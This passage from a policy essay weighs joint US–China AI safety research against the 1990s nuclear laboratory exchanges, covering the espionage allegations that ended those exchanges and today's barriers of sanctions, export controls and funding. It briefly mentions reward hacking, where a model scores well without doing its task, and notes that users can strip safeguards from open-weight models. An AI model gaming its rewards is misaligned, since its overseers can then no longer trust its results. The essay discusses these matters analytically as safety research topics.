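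Research on incident reporting depends even less on secret information. Researchers would have to settle what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to be reported, and who should receive which details. Their answers could be immediately useful for the new US–China warning channel.

The two countries have to be more selective about what they share on evaluations. Singer would let them compare how they set up teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses, but not share the prompts that extract sensitive data from it or the specialist biology information that testers give it. Those details would help testers most, but a list of successful attacks would also help criminals.

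Research on making models behave well can also raise their capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety technique that also improved performance. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better-rated ones. Work on reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, also raises capabilities, because an agent that stops cheating does its tasks better. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend, among the subjects ready for exchange, but this overlap with capabilities suggests it is one of the harder subjects to exchange.

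The arguments for joint research are more persuasive when they concern open-weight models. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that users cannot remove after downloading a model. People everywhere use Chinese open models, so both countries would benefit from a solution. A solution would also help Chinese companies keep publishing their models, which makes the subject more attractive to them than most safety work.

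### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s. The main account comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed the American laboratory at Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the programme. He defends the programme in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), so there is reason for some caution about his verdict on its benefits.

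The contacts began with basic physics. Chinese delegations visited Los Alamos from 1978, and some Chinese scientists later worked at its particle accelerator. In 1990 China let five Americans visit its nuclear test site at Lop Nur, although it knew only two were full-time weapons scientists. The other three were associated with intelligence analysis. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, American visitors learned details about the rock and the depth of the tunnels that later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely.

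Washington approved a formal programme in July 1994. That October, Chinese hosts gave Hecker a list of eight subjects for joint work, including lasers, accelerators, shock waves and computational physics. Only one concerned proliferation and safeguards, and the State Department kept the early programme mostly to that subject. The two sides began joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 they held a week-long demonstration in Beijing of equipment for guarding and keeping track of nuclear material.

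The Americans mostly offered to cooperate on protecting nuclear material, the work that least interested the Chinese weapons scientists. In 2004 Hu Side, who had led China's nuclear weapons academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on this and related tasks. The rest were more interested in basic science, which would help the academy maintain its weapons without testing them. AI companies may likewise have little interest in an offer limited to incident forms and test protocols.

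China also once asked the United States for a safety technology and was refused. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, brought home a Chinese request for help with electronic locks for nuclear weapons. The United States had shared the locks' basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but American officials said the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow them to help China. Agnew thought the refusal was short-sighted, and it is hard to see how leaving Chinese weapons without locks made Americans safer.

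Hecker thinks China's main gain was an understanding of how American laboratories organise research, and that it cared less about particular facts. China later rebuilt its weapons academy along similar lines, with large experiments, strong computing and its own graduate school. Much of this understanding came from students and open publications as well as the visits. But cooperation can still strengthen a rival when nobody reveals classified data, so a rule against sharing such data would not prevent it.

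The exchange did not lead China to restrain its nuclear testing either. Hu's academy carried out a nuclear test in October 1994, the same week he was hosting Hecker's delegation. China signed the test-ban treaty two years later, after it had finished the tests it wanted.

### How espionage allegations ended the exchanges

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information on American warheads, including the advanced W-88. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen designs, and newspapers reported a breach at Los Alamos. The programme's workshops began in 1996, so they could not have been the source of what the informant revealed, although the timing does not rule out earlier visits as the source.

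A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, which had probably sped up some of its weapons work, but advised against giving up scientific contacts. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, rejects the suggestion that the exchanges were uncontrolled and describes strict controls from the start. The programme still ended, as American agencies and Congress discouraged contact and China cut its ties with the American laboratories.

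When both sides considered restarting the programme in 2003, Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the weapons laboratories, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The laboratories never resumed the programme.

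Hu told Hecker that the wording mattered so much because the Cox Report had convinced many people in China, including some of the scientists' own friends and relatives, that the country's famous weapons scientists had merely copied American designs. The general wanted their reputation restored. This is the R in the earlier test, a country's gain or loss in standing, and here it outweighed the scientific benefits. Chinese AI developers, whom American agencies accuse of building their models by distillation, could easily feel the same way.

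China's weapons academy had also been working with Russian laboratories since the early 1990s, and Hecker found signs that this work continued long after the American exchange ended. Washington had lost much of its insight into the Chinese programme, but China could still learn from Russia, which had far more experience of nuclear testing.

Cooperation lasted longer in the civilian sector. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped China improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Chinese experts had at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. They changed their minds only after several visits and workshops that drew on American experience of the September 2001 attacks. China accepted the help because it had come to see nuclear terrorism as a danger to itself, and the United States did not have to offer anything else.

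### What stands in the way now

Bucknall and colleagues explain that American academics who work with Chinese partners usually have to check them against sanctions lists and consult the government's list of controlled technologies. The Entity List, which includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, restricts exports and does not forbid co-writing papers, but a cautious university may decide that a joint project isn't worth the trouble. Visas are another difficulty, as participants in the unofficial US–China meeting of October 2025 recognised.

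Political pressure is making American institutions more cautious. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, claims that the Department of Energy's research partnerships have helped China's military and technological rise. Hecker thinks it sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

China has its own restrictions. After 2013 it severely limited foreign travel for the nuclear experts who met Hecker's group at Stanford University, so most of their seminars moved to Beijing. AI work is less secret than nuclear weapons work, but Beijing has become more protective of it. Under the export controls it proposed in October 2026, a joint study of an unpublished model could need a licence. Since 2022 companies have also needed a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, which could delay a study of how real users misuse a model.

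Money is also hard to send. Nick Corvino, writing for ChinaTalk, describes independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money", according to EconoTimes, so a foreign grant could help them a lot. But a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through that partner's bank account. Established universities can manage this much more easily than a small independent group.

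Even with support from both presidents, a project needs officials who can approve it. The Asia Society argues that without agencies able to test models and authorise further work, an agreement between leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". Officials on each side may also distrust the other's motives. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, supports AI talks partly because they help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That argument may win support for talks in Washington, but it gives any Chinese security official who reads it a reason to refuse them.

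### An inducement or a shared interest?

Joint safety research is mainly a shared interest. In the earlier test, it adds to S, the safety that each country gains from the agreement itself, so it makes a poor bargaining chip. If Beijing broke a promise about open-weight models and Washington responded by ending joint work on incident reporting, Americans would be less likely to hear about the next accident in a Chinese laboratory.

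Joint safety research is also an incentive for some people. A visa, a grant or foreign computing time could persuade a Chinese academic to study deception in AI models instead of something more profitable. Credit from a respected foreign tester could persuade a company to publish its results before launch. These changes would be useful, and they are small enough that the people receiving the benefits could make them without a treaty. A ministry deciding whether to accept inspections would give those benefits very little weight.

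Research could still make a later agreement easier to reach. American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods for measuring nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control. An open method for checking training runs could do the same for AI by limiting what inspectors learn about everything else in a data centre. That would lower C, the cost to China of accepting inspection.

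University researchers and civilian institutes are best placed to start joint research, because their joint nuclear work survived when the weapons laboratories' did not. The two governments could also answer General Qian's question in advance with a short public statement that the research is legal and benefits both countries.
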